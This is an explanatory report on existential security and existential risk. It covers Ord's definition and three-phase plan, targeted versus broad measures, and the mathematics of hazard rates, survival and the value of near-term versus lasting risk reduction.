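# Existential security: aiming for lasting safety or reducing particular existential risks

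## What is existential security, and what is the alternative?

Existential security is a state in which the total risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, is low over the whole future. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the term its current meaning in his book *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* (2020), which makes reaching that state the first goal of a very long-term strategy. Most research in the area addresses one danger at a time, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or misaligned artificial intelligence (AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend). People who care about the same outcome disagree over whether this narrower work will lead to lasting safety.

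### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord explained "potential" as the set of futures that humanity could still bring about. Extinction shrinks that set to a single future with no human choices in it. An unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia leaves only a few poor options.

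Permanence matters more here than the number of deaths. Ord noted that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe and perhaps one in ten worldwide, yet civilisation did not collapse. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the point by comparing a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. As David Thorstad, also a philosopher, recounts in *High risk, low reward*, Parfit thought the second war many times worse because survivors of the first could rebuild over some centuries.

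Definitions of existential risk differ on whose potential counts. Nick Bostrom, whose papers shaped the field, refers to the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life". *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013) quotes and adopts his definition. If humanity died out and another intelligent species evolved later, the potential might have survived on Bostrom's wording, but Ord says explicitly that he does not want to count such a case. He does count humanity's own successors, even digital ones, if they could fulfil the potential that humans have now.

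Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, from one source or from all sources together. This probability has to be stated for a time span. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given period, provided that none has happened before it. If the staff of a café break one drinking glass in fifty every week, a glass that is whole on Monday morning has a hazard rate of 2 percent per week. Its cumulative risk over a year, the chance that it breaks at some point during that year, is about 65 percent. Putting the glass away on a high shelf lowers its hazard rate from that day on. For humanity, writers usually take a century as the period, and here too a small hazard rate that never falls makes catastrophe nearly certain in the end.

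### Ord's definition and his plan

Ord describes existential security as a place of safety "where existential risk is low and stays low". A century that avoids catastrophe only by luck does not qualify, nor does a safe century followed by a dangerous one. Ord thinks zero risk is impossible and warns that trying to reach it could backfire. He treats risk as a budget that all future generations have to share. The hazard rate must fall a long way this century, then either keep falling or level off at a low enough rate.

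Under this definition, a regime that eliminated the risk of extinction by making a terrible society permanent would not have achieved existential security, because a permanent dystopia is itself an existential catastrophe.

Reaching security is the first of three phases in Ord's plan. The second is the long reflection, in which humanity works out what would be worth doing with the future before it commits itself to anything irreversible. The third is achieving humanity's potential, whatever the reflection has shown that to be. Security comes first because a civilisation can safely put off its hardest moral questions only if it expects to survive. Security is therefore a means in this plan, so people with quite different ideas of a good future could all want it.

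Ord divides the work of the first phase into two strands. The first, preserving humanity's potential, means getting out of immediate danger through direct work on the most pressing risks and near-term changes to norms and institutions. The second, protecting that potential, means setting up lasting safeguards that make failure almost impossible over the long run. Ord compares preserving to fighting the latest fire, and protecting to making sure that fire never again poses a serious threat. Protection would require major changes in how humanity governs itself and more general resilience to catastrophe. Ord thinks humanity would not need to foresee every danger if it had made a habit of catching new ones as they arose.

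The second strand rests on Ord's view, given in the Future of Life Institute interview, that humanity's power has grown exponentially while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". A typical species lasts about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* has had about 200,000 of them, which makes humanity something like an adolescent, strong enough to get into trouble but used to planning only a few hours ahead. Ord thought it extremely hard to slow technology down, because other countries would overtake any country that held back. He therefore focused on increasing wisdom, including through institutions that help states escape situations where each acts in its own interest and all end up worse off.

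Ord writes that people can work on preserving and protecting in parallel, but summaries of the plan sometimes omit this. The entry *Existential security* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good), presents them as two successive substages. The difference matters because the two compete for money and talent today if they run in parallel, whereas nobody would need to think about permanent safeguards until the present dangers were over if they were successive.

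### Where the idea came from

The idea of a dangerous period followed by safety is older than the term "existential security". In a passage that Thorstad quotes, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and finding that it could save and take lives on an enormous scale. Some limit what they allow themselves to do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Parfit wrote in 2011 that humanity lives "during the hinge of history" and would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely in the next few centuries.

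The time of perils hypothesis takes its name from Sagan's phrase. The usual version, given in *Charting the precipice*, a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. The hypothesis is a forecast, and existential security is the lasting safety it predicts if humanity gets through. A person can want existential security and still doubt the forecast. Thorstad, for one, argues that the hypothesis lacks good support.

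People who accept the forecast also disagree about why risk would fall. In Sagan's account, the survivors made themselves safe by deliberate restraint. The researcher Carl Shulman, in a 2022 comment that appears in EA Forum's *Time of perils*, expects the hazard rate to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, mostly for technological reasons. He argues that wealth protects against natural disasters, small local supply chains regrow after disruption, and settlements in space let civilisation survive the loss of any one place. Only some of the developments he lists, such as AI systems that enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction, look like safeguards that people would have to set up deliberately.

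The philosopher William MacAskill used the term "existential security" before Ord's book came out. In January 2018 he discussed the long reflection with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018). One possibility was that humanity, having basically solved existential risks, would spend hundreds or thousands of years on moral reflection before spreading to the stars. That September, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, he said that before this reflection humanity should reduce extinction risks "down basically to zero" and so reach "existential security". It should then develop a society that can reflect and keep its options open, perhaps for a million years. MacAskill thought it very unlikely that history would be so orderly.

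Ord broadened the idea of existential security to cover every permanent loss of potential, where MacAskill had spoken only of extinction. MacAskill had also described risk as near zero, which Ord replaced with a total risk that stays small over all time, so that people could calculate with it.

Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, published the same year as Ord's book, uses the term differently, for a proposed security policy framework centred on the survival of humanity rather than the survival of the state. It covers man-made threats whose effects could range from the collapse of civilisation to extinction. States and global political institutions would protect humankind over many generations through capabilities, mutual restraint and resilience. Scholars of international relations still use this meaning. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential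 security*, applies it to nuclear weapons as an alternative to national security, and Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, start from it to examine critically the role of "security" in such debates.

The world could have existential security in one sense but not the other. States might adopt Sears's framework in full and still fail to reduce the risk, or some technology might lower the risk and keep it low without any change in security doctrine. The rest of this report uses the term only in Ord's sense, a low total risk over the whole future. By 2023, "existential security" was also being used more loosely for work on existential risk in general, including in the names of a team at Rethink Priorities and a summit.

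### Taking dangers one at a time

The alternative to pursuing existential security directly is to pick an identified danger, estimate how likely it is, and find and carry out ways to make it less likely before turning to the next. This approach doesn't require a theory of how humanity stays safe for a million years.

Work on particular risks need not be short-sighted either. Ord points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that preventing a near-term event can have an expected value that grows with all of humanity's long-term potential, because the event would rule out any later recovery. Beckstead thought that reducing existential risk might be the most attractive way to influence the far future, partly because it takes almost no knowledge of what that future will contain. Researchers can study the largest specific risks in some detail, but it is much harder to predict which change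 in values or institutions will still matter in a thousand years. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) accordingly describe the standard case for it as focusing on a small set of risks.

The two approaches lead to different work on engineered pandemics, for example. A typical measure in the one-at-a-time approach is restricting access to biological agents that a terrorist could turn into a weapon. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt treats this as one of several layers of defence. A disaster has to get through every layer, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of getting through each one, and halving any of them halves the probability of disaster. If much effort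 has gone into restricting access and none into technology that slows an outbreak, the chance of getting through the neglected layer is probably easier to halve.

One measure on Shulman's list aims at lasting safety by making detection, barriers and sterilisation so cheap that they are everywhere, which would make civilisation immune to biological threats. This protection would work against any pathogen, whoever released it, for as long as people maintained the equipment. Access controls, by contrast, have to keep up with each new technique and work only while they are enforced. But a world with perfect protection against disease could still destroy itself in some other way. Lasting safety from one danger is therefore a part of existential security, and how large a part depends on what other dangers remain.

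### Three distinctions that cross

Discussions of this choice conflate three distinctions that correlate but are logically separate. A good deal of confusion comes from treating a point about one as a point about another.

Beckstead drew the distinction between targeted and broad measures in his 2013 dissertation. His example of a very targeted measure was preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth, and his example of a very broad one was improving education for talented young people. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future was somewhere in between. Broad approaches rely on benefits that spread from person to person in ways nobody can foresee in detail. His talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013) contrasted addressing specific pivotal challenges with improving humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them. Bostrom describes his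 rule of thumb, to maximise the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, as neutral between the two approaches.

According to the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, this distinction can refer to how many causal paths lead from a measure to its effect or to how many steps each path has. Promoting peace lowers existential risk through many long paths, while handing out bed nets against malaria saves lives through one short path. A participant in the 2015 online discussion *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?* preferred to use "broad" for many paths and "indirect" for many steps, and observed that indirect measures are typically more speculative.

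One argument for broad measures uses a historical example. Beckstead imagines a reader in 1500 who learns from a novel that telephones might one day exist and wants the future to use them well. Drafting telephone designs would have been useless, but becoming a teacher might have helped. Ord replies that most existential risk today comes from technologies that date from the mid-twentieth century or later, so people now have specific risks to target, which the reader in 1500 did not. He adds that broad measures already receive tens of thousands of times as much funding as targeted ones. This is a strong argument about where the next dollar should go this decade. It is weaker for dangers from technologies not yet invented, because there people today are in roughly the same position as the reader in 1500.

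Measures also differ in when they lower risk, whether in the next few decades or over the longer run. This distinction separates Ord's two strands. It concerns when the hazard rate falls, which differs from when people benefit, because averting a catastrophe benefits everyone who lives afterwards.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides risks, rather than the measures against them, into state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. In an example from the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a large asteroid is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029 if no one tries to deflect it. A step risk comes from making a change, and its size generally does not depend on how long the change takes. The standard example is the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to *How Do AI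 Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), total risk would jump at that point and then probably stop rising, either because the catastrophe had happened or because the new system could prevent all later ones.

State risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly, but step risk gives no general reason for speed or delay. Reducing one kind of risk can increase the other. For example, delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to make it safe, but it also prolongs exposure to the state risks of nuclear war and asteroids.

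Man-made dangers can be state risks, so the EA Forum entry's inference that most existential risk comes from transitions is shaky. The entry relies on a correlation between natural dangers and state risk, and between man-made dangers and step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* counts nuclear war as a state risk, since every year with large arsenals adds to the total risk. Engineered pandemics look similar, because although inventing the tools is a step, every further year brings another chance of misuse once many people have them.

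The table classifies some measures by all three distinctions. The war in its third row is what Ord calls a risk factor, which raises the probability of an existential catastrophe but need not be one itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) explains that a war can push countries towards using weapons of mass destruction or developing worse ones.

| Measure | Targeted or broad | When it lowers risk | Kind of risk |
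|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to dangerous pathogens | Targeted | Now, while enforcement lasts | State |
| Detection, barriers and sterilisation everywhere | Targeted at disease, but covers unforeseen pathogens | Later, for as long as people maintain them | State |
| Preventing a major war in the next ten years | Broad | Soon | State and step |
| Making the first superintelligent AI safe | Targeted | At the transition, perhaps for good | Step |
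| Teaching children to be good stewards of the future | Broad | From some decades on | State and step |

Targeted work can have lasting effects, as with sterilisation, and broad work can reduce risk quickly, as with an averted war. An argument for broad measures is therefore not by itself an argument for lasting ones. The two approaches may overlap in the superintelligence row. If a successful transition really did end most later risk, work on that single danger would also be the most direct route to existential security.

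### A gap in the research

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, ran a competition for project ideas. One entry, *Optimal strategies for existential security*, said the effective altruism community had no consensus on how best to achieve existential security, partly because it lacked high-quality, in-depth research on the question. Most research had dealt with reducing specific existential risks. The entry called for a major project in which economists, philosophers, sociologists and specialists in policy and international relations would identify the best strategies and the most effective actions for policymakers.

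The entry is weak evidence about the state of research, because it is a single paragraph that doesn't survey the literature and its claim about consensus covers only one community. Its description of where the effort had gone does fit what Greaves and Tarsney wrote a year later about the standard case for longtermism. The entrant also assumed that existential security needs its own strategies, which someone who works on pandemics or nuclear weapons might dispute. The open question is whether reducing the largest dangers one after another will make the total risk over the whole future low, or whether humanity has to build lasting safety as a separate project.

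## How low must risk fall for long survival to be likely?

The simplest argument for pursuing lasting safety directly is that without it, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) come close to this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*, concluding that anyone who thinks the hazard rate is high today can hope for a long future only if the danger is temporary. The mathematics is sound, but it proves a narrower claim than people usually draw from it.

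### The survival product

To survive many centuries, humanity has to survive each one in turn. If r₁ is the hazard rate of the first century, r₂ that of the second and so on, the chance of getting through n centuries is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

Cumulative risk is one minus this product. Economists often treat time as continuous instead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate at each moment as δ and the chance of surviving to a given date as exp(−∫δ dt), where the integral is the area under a graph of the hazard rate from now until that date. An area of 0.1 means a cumulative risk of about 9.5 percent, 1 means 63 percent, and 5 means 99.3 percent. They call the area "cumulative risk", but since that term means a probability here, this report uses "accumulated hazard" for the area, or for the sum of the rates when time is divided into centuries.

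Humanity has some chance of surviving forever only if the accumulated hazard is finite. The number 1 − r is never larger than exp(−r), so the product, which is the chance of surviving every century, is never larger than exp of minus the sum of all the rates. If that sum grows without limit, the product shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite, the rates after some century add up to less than one half, so the chance of failing after that century is also less than one half. Some chance of permanent survival then remains, provided that no single century is sure to be fatal. Statisticians who study lifespans know this result well, and *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) uses the term "cure fraction" for the share of cases that never fail because the accumulated hazard stays finite.

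A rate that falls towards zero may still fall too slowly. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent in the first century, a half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third, and so on, catastrophe is eventually certain, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the rates are instead 1 percent, a quarter of 1 percent, a ninth of 1 percent, and so on, they add up to only about 1.6 percent, which leaves humanity a 98.4 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) likewise finds that a risk that falls in proportion to 1/t^α has a finite total only if α is greater than one.

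### Ord's two futures and the risk budget

In *The Precipice*, Ord compares two futures that both begin with a risk of 1 percent per century. In the first, the risk stays at that level, and humanity lasts 100 centuries on average, about 5 percent of the time it has already existed. It has a 37 percent chance of outliving that average, about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 centuries, and no chance of lasting forever.

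In the second future the rate falls by a tenth every century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent, and so on. These rates add up to 10 percent, and multiplying the chances of surviving each century gives humanity about a 90.5 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, pictures such a case by asking how long a period at the starting rate would be equally dangerous. For a risk that falls by a tenth each century the answer is ten centuries, so an endless future on Ord's second path is about as risky as a millennium on the first.

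Ord wants all generations to share a single risk budget, which can never be replenished. Because hazard rates add up, keeping the total risk to 10 percent allows an accumulated hazard of about 0.105. A century at 1 percent risk uses 0.01 of that, so the budget would run out after ten such centuries. Ord puts the risk over the present century at about one in six, which would use 0.18. On his estimate, this century alone exceeds a 10 percent budget, and it would use almost half of a budget that allowed a total risk of one in three.

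Long survival depends on the combined risk from all dangers, so eliminating most of them one at a time may not be enough. If people eliminated nine dangers out of ten and the tenth stayed at one in 1,000 per century, humanity would last 1,000 centuries on average and then fail. Research on backup copies shows how hard it is to overcome such a remaining risk. Eubanks imagines someone who stores data on hard drives that each have an even chance of failing in any year, adds one drive a year and replaces those that break. The data has about a 29 percent chance of lasting for ever. Sandberg and Armstrong show that permanent survival is possible even if the number of copies grows more slowly, with the logarithm of time. Both results require the copies to fail independently. If some event could destroy all the copies at once, such as a giant comet hitting the planet in Eubanks's example, and its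 yearly chance never falls towards zero, permanent survival is impossible, however many copies there are.

*Survivorship curves and existential risk* treats a step risk as a single impulse of hazard, so it adds to this sum once, while a state risk keeps adding to it for as long as the state lasts. A future with three transitions and no other risks therefore has a finite accumulated hazard, even if all three are very dangerous. But an endless series of equally risky transitions would be as fatal as a state risk that never ends.

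### How low is low enough

A phrase such as "persistent negligible risk" is ambiguous, because a rate that is negligible over one span of time can make survival very unlikely over a longer one. A risk of one in 10,000 per century is nearly negligible over the next 10,000 years. But a billion years is 10 million centuries, and the chance of surviving all of them at that rate is about 1 in 10^434. The table gives the constant rates that would make survival likely over different spans.

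| Span | Constant rate per century for a 50% chance of survival | Constant rate per century for a 90% chance | Chance of survival at 1 in 10,000 per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 1 in 145 | 1 in 950 | 99% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 14,400 | 1 in 95,000 | 37% |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 95 million | 1 in 10^434 |
| 1 trillion years | 1 in 14 billion | 1 in 95 billion | Practically none |

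*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) uses the same formula to show that, if the risk per century is constant, even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving a billion years requires that risk to be below about two in a million. (Thorstad reports 1.6 in a million, but the formula gives about 1.8.) Many people who hope for such a long future put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent, so the risk would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

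Natural dangers alone could prevent humanity from surviving for a billion years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) infers from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that the chance of natural extinction is probably below one in 870,000 per year, or about one in 8,700 per century. The true figure may be much lower. If it were close to the bound and people never learned to prevent natural disasters, surviving that long would be extremely unlikely even without man-made dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only man-made catastrophes, so humanity can "survive" in their model and still eventually die out from natural causes.

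Long survival is also easier to achieve if the future is finite. The researcher Michael Aird points out that the risk needn't keep falling if the future will end for some other reason, such as the death of the last stars. Suppose that end comes in a trillion years, and people reduce the risk to one in 100 trillion per year and keep it there. The total risk is then about 1 percent, although the same rate would make catastrophe certain over an infinite time. Similarly, the slowly falling rate of 1 percent per century, then a half of 1 percent, then a third, makes catastrophe certain eventually but leaves about an 85 percent chance of lasting a billion years. The chance of surviving any finite period depends on how much risk accumulates during it, so the test for survival "for ever" can make the prospects look either worse or better than they are.

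### When nobody knows the rate

All these calculations assume a known hazard rate, and critics object that a model with one known, constant rate assumes eventual extinction. The essay *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* illustrates a point about the value of reducing risk with a rate of 50 percent per century, which gives humanity two centuries on average. A commenter replied that this implies a chance of around 1 in 10^3000 of surviving for a million years, the lifespan of a typical mammal species. The commenter called that absurd and attributed it to treating a constant rate as infinitely certain. The author answered that the rate was only an example and that the argument could also work with a falling rate.

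More moderate rates also make long survival very unlikely. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per year. At that rate, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, which seems plausible if depressing, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which seems far too low. The essay gives several reasons not to be sure of a fixed rate. Some dangers are step risks. Others may not exist, in which case waiting longer doesn't make them any more likely to strike. Stern's figure may also be wrong. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought it was at least ten times too high.

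An example shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose someone thinks two hypotheses are equally likely. In the first, humanity faces a 20 percent risk every century for ever. In the second, it faces a 20 percent risk this century and none afterwards. The risk this century is the same in both, so estimating present risk can't show which is true. Humanity's chance of lasting for ever is zero under the first hypothesis and 80 percent under the second, which averages to 40 percent.

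If humanity survives ten centuries, the second hypothesis becomes more likely. The chance of surviving that long was about 11 percent under the first hypothesis and 80 percent under the second, so the probability of the second rises to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.11), or about 88 percent. Averaged over both hypotheses, the risk for the eleventh century is 2.4 percent. If humanity survives twenty centuries, the average risk for the next century is 0.3 percent.

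This can happen without the world becoming any safer, because the change is in what the observer knows. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) studies the general tendency of things that have lasted long to last longer still. It shows that if the hazard rate is constant but unknown, the effective rate falls over time, because survival is evidence against the high values. A person in the eleventh century would therefore have good reason to feel safer even if no one had built any safeguards.

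Whether survivors can reason like this about their own past is disputed, because nobody could be around to observe the opposite result. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this selection effect does not bias estimates of catastrophic risk. The 40 percent figure doesn't depend on the answer, because it comes from today's credences without any updating.

Economists had already encountered the same mathematics with interest rates, which shrink the present value of a future dollar just as a hazard rate shrinks the probability of survival. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argued that when the future interest rate is uncertain, we should average the discount factors (the present values of a future dollar under each possible rate) rather than the rates themselves. The high-rate scenarios soon contribute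 almost nothing to that average, so the effective rate falls over time towards the lowest possible rate, which may be zero.

The same argument applies to survival probabilities as to discount factors. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be Stern's 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent. Averaging the two rates gives 0.055 percent, which implies a 0.4 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years. The correct method is to average the two survival probabilities, which gives 18 percent.

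In one respect, the argument about survival is more secure than the argument about discount rates that it parallels. Economists puzzled for years over a second, equally plausible way of handling uncertain interest rates that gave the opposite result, until Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, resolved the puzzle in favour of a declining rate. Survival raises no such puzzle, because the overall chance of surviving is the average of the chances under each hypothesis, weighted by credence.

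*Should We Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate?* (2009) finds that Weitzman's result holds if shocks to the return on capital persist, but not if they are unrelated from one period to the next. The same is true of hazard rates. If a single coin toss set the rate at either 20 percent or zero for every century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting for ever. If a new toss set it each century, the effective rate would stay at 10 percent and humanity would have almost no chance of surviving for long. Uncertainty therefore makes long survival more likely only when it is about lasting features of the world, such as whether new technologies eventually stop creating new dangers.

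Even lasting uncertainty about the rate of risk improves the odds of long survival only to a limited extent if every hypothesis involves a constant rate above zero. Ord uses a calculation by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace that starts by treating all rates between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely. If those are rates per century, the chance of surviving n centuries is 1/(n + 1), or about one in 10 million for a billion years. That is far higher than it would be if the rate were known to be 50 percent, but it is still tiny and shrinks towards zero over longer periods. If the rate is certain to be above some floor, the effective rate eventually stops falling. A substantial chance of a very long future therefore requires some real credence in futures where the accumulated hazard stays small.

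The main disagreement is about how likely humanity is to achieve lasting safety, and mathematics cannot settle it. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When asked why not 0.5 or 50 percent, its author replied that the figure was a subjective judgement. Thorstad's complaint that the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support applies fully here. The objection to constant-rate models defeats the claim that humanity is surely doomed, but it is not evidence that safety is likely.

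### What the original claim needs

Catastrophe is certain only if time has no end and the accumulated hazard is infinite in every future that deserves any credence. Over a finite span, catastrophe is nearly certain if the accumulated hazard is sure to reach about five before the span ends.

Failing to reach existential security does not imply either condition. Suppose the hazard rate falls by a tenth each century, as in Ord's example, but starts at 20 percent per century instead of 1 percent. Humanity then has about a 12 percent chance of never failing. A total risk of 88 percent is too high to count as security, but failure isn't certain. The claim is true for an endless future if "existential security" means only that the accumulated hazard is finite, but it is false on Ord's definition, which requires the total risk to be low.

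Meeting Ord's standard is therefore much harder than keeping survival possible. For a 90 percent chance of lasting, the hazard rates, if known, must add up to about 0.1 from now until the end. But the formula doesn't depend on how people lower the rates, so a long run of separate successes against particular dangers would work as well as one permanent safeguard, provided the successes kept pace with new dangers or new dangers stopped appearing.

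## Which is worth more, cutting near-term or long-term risk?

The chance of long-term survival is the product of the chances of surviving each century. Every century counts equally in that product, so it doesn't show where a given effort would do the most good, which depends on how much of the future each cut in risk would save. *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (Ord 2014) offers a simple model in which reducing risk has large but not overwhelming value, and asks what would have to be true for that value to be vast. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018) writes out the algebra and extends it. Thorstad cites Sittler under the surname Adamczewski, so the model is known as the Ord–Adamczewski model. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) uses it to argue against the common belief that high risk makes risk reduction more valuable.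 *High risk, low reward* is the later version of that argument.

### A cut in one century

The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, that the hazard rate is r in every century, and that nothing of value follows a catastrophe. A century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it. The first century is then worth v(1 − r) in expectation, the second v(1 − r)², and so on, so the whole future is worth

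v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 percent per century this comes to 4v, the value of four centuries. At 0.1 percent it comes to 999v.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave all later risk unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival brings the value of this century, v, plus the expected value of everything after it, v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv.

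The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A 10 percent cut is worth 0.1v whether the risk is 20 percent or 0.2 percent, and even eliminating the risk is worth only v, the value of one century. Sittler quotes Ord's explanation that high risk leaves little future to save, while low risk can't be reduced by much in absolute terms, and no level in between does better. Halving the risk would still add the equivalent of half a century of civilisation, which is a great deal. But Sittler notes that it might require people to give up new technologies or live under much stronger surveillance, so the sacrifices could be on the same scale as the benefit.

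The result depends on measuring cuts as a share of the existing risk. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.01v/r, which is 0.05v at a risk of 20 percent and 0.5v at 2 percent. The more useful measure depends on how much a given amount of work can reduce the risk. If halving a small risk is about as hard as halving a large one, the level of risk doesn't matter. According to the EA Forum post *Existential risk*, Ord said in a podcast interview that the work is worth doing whether the risk is high or low. Low risk means a longer future to protect, while a high risk is probably neglected, so extra work on it achieves more.

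Assuming that all centuries are equally valuable seems too pessimistic, since later ones may have more people with better lives, so Thorstad also considers cases where value grows. If the nth century is worth n times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r, where v is the present century's value and r is the risk per century. If the nth century is worth n² times as much, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². In both cases the cut is worth less when the risk is higher, which weakens the case for it among people who think the danger is great. At a risk of 0.02 percent per century, a 10 percent cut is worth 500v with linear growth and 5 million v with quadratic growth. At 20 percent, it is worth 0.5v and 4.5v. Even with cubic growth, a rough picture of a civilisation spreading through space in every direction, the cut at 20 percent risk is worth only 60.5v.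 If value grew exponentially and fast enough to outpace the risk, the total would have no limit, but in *High risk, low reward* Thorstad finds endless exponential growth implausible. At 2.1 percent a year, income per person would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries.

### A cut that lasts

If people could lower the risk by the fraction f in every century, for ever, the value of the future would rise to v(1 − (1 − f)r)/((1 − f)r). The gain over the original value is

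(f/(1 − f)) × (v/r).

At a risk of 20 percent, a permanent 10 percent cut is worth 0.56v, compared with 0.1v for the same cut in this century alone. A permanent 90 percent cut is worth 45v. Thorstad concludes that even lasting reductions have modest value if risk is high, and doubts that anyone could make one last for millions of years.

The choice between near-term and long-term work depends more on the ratio of their values than on the size of either. If the risk per century is r, permanently cutting it by a fraction f is worth 1/((1 − f)r) times as much as cutting it by f for one century. For a 10 percent cut, the ratio is 5.6 when the risk is 20 percent and 556 when it is 0.2 percent. A permanent cut has less of an advantage when risk is high because humanity probably won't survive long enough to benefit from the later reductions.

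A cut in risk that lasts n centuries and then disappears is worth the permanent value multiplied by 1 − (1 − (1 − f)r)ⁿ. At a risk of 20 percent per century, a 10 percent cut that lasts ten centuries is worth 0.48v, or 86 percent of the value of a permanent cut. At 0.2 percent, the same ten-century cut is worth only about 1v, compared with 56v for a permanent one. Someone therefore has a strong reason to hold out for permanent measures if they expect risk to stay low, but little reason if they expect it to stay high for ever.

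Whether a reduction in risk lasts can determine whether a proposal is cost-effective. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion on biosecurity, assuming that this would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent and that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. On their highest estimate of the danger, a 2 percent chance per century, each year of life saved would cost 12.5 cents. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad points out that people saved from a pandemic may still die in some other catastrophe. If the total risk is 20 percent per century, the cost rises to $50. If the spending also lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises to $250. Thorstad's benchmark for good global health programmes is about $100, so at this level of total risk the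 programme beats the benchmark only if its effect lasts.

### If the danger is temporary

Near-term work becomes far more valuable under the time of perils hypothesis. In Thorstad's version, the risk is r for N centuries and then falls for good to a lower level, q. Once humanity is safe, the future is worth V = v(1 − q)/q. A cut of f in this century's risk alone is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V.

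The term before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which cannot exceed v. The term after it is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. The cut averts a catastrophe this century with probability fr, humanity then survives the remaining dangerous centuries with probability (1 − r)^(N−1), and the safe future it reaches is worth V. The table gives the value of a 10 percent cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20 percent per century.

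| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1 percent | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01 percent | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(The prose of the 2022 paper, and of a late draft of *High risk, low reward*, pairs the figure of 160v with a later risk of 0.1 percent. The formula and Thorstad's own table both give 16v for that case.)

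Near-term work has enormous value only if the period of danger is short and the risk after it is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day this weekend with one who has the same chance each day this year. The first needs only to survive the weekend and should do a great deal to stay alive, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and should try to enjoy the time that is left.

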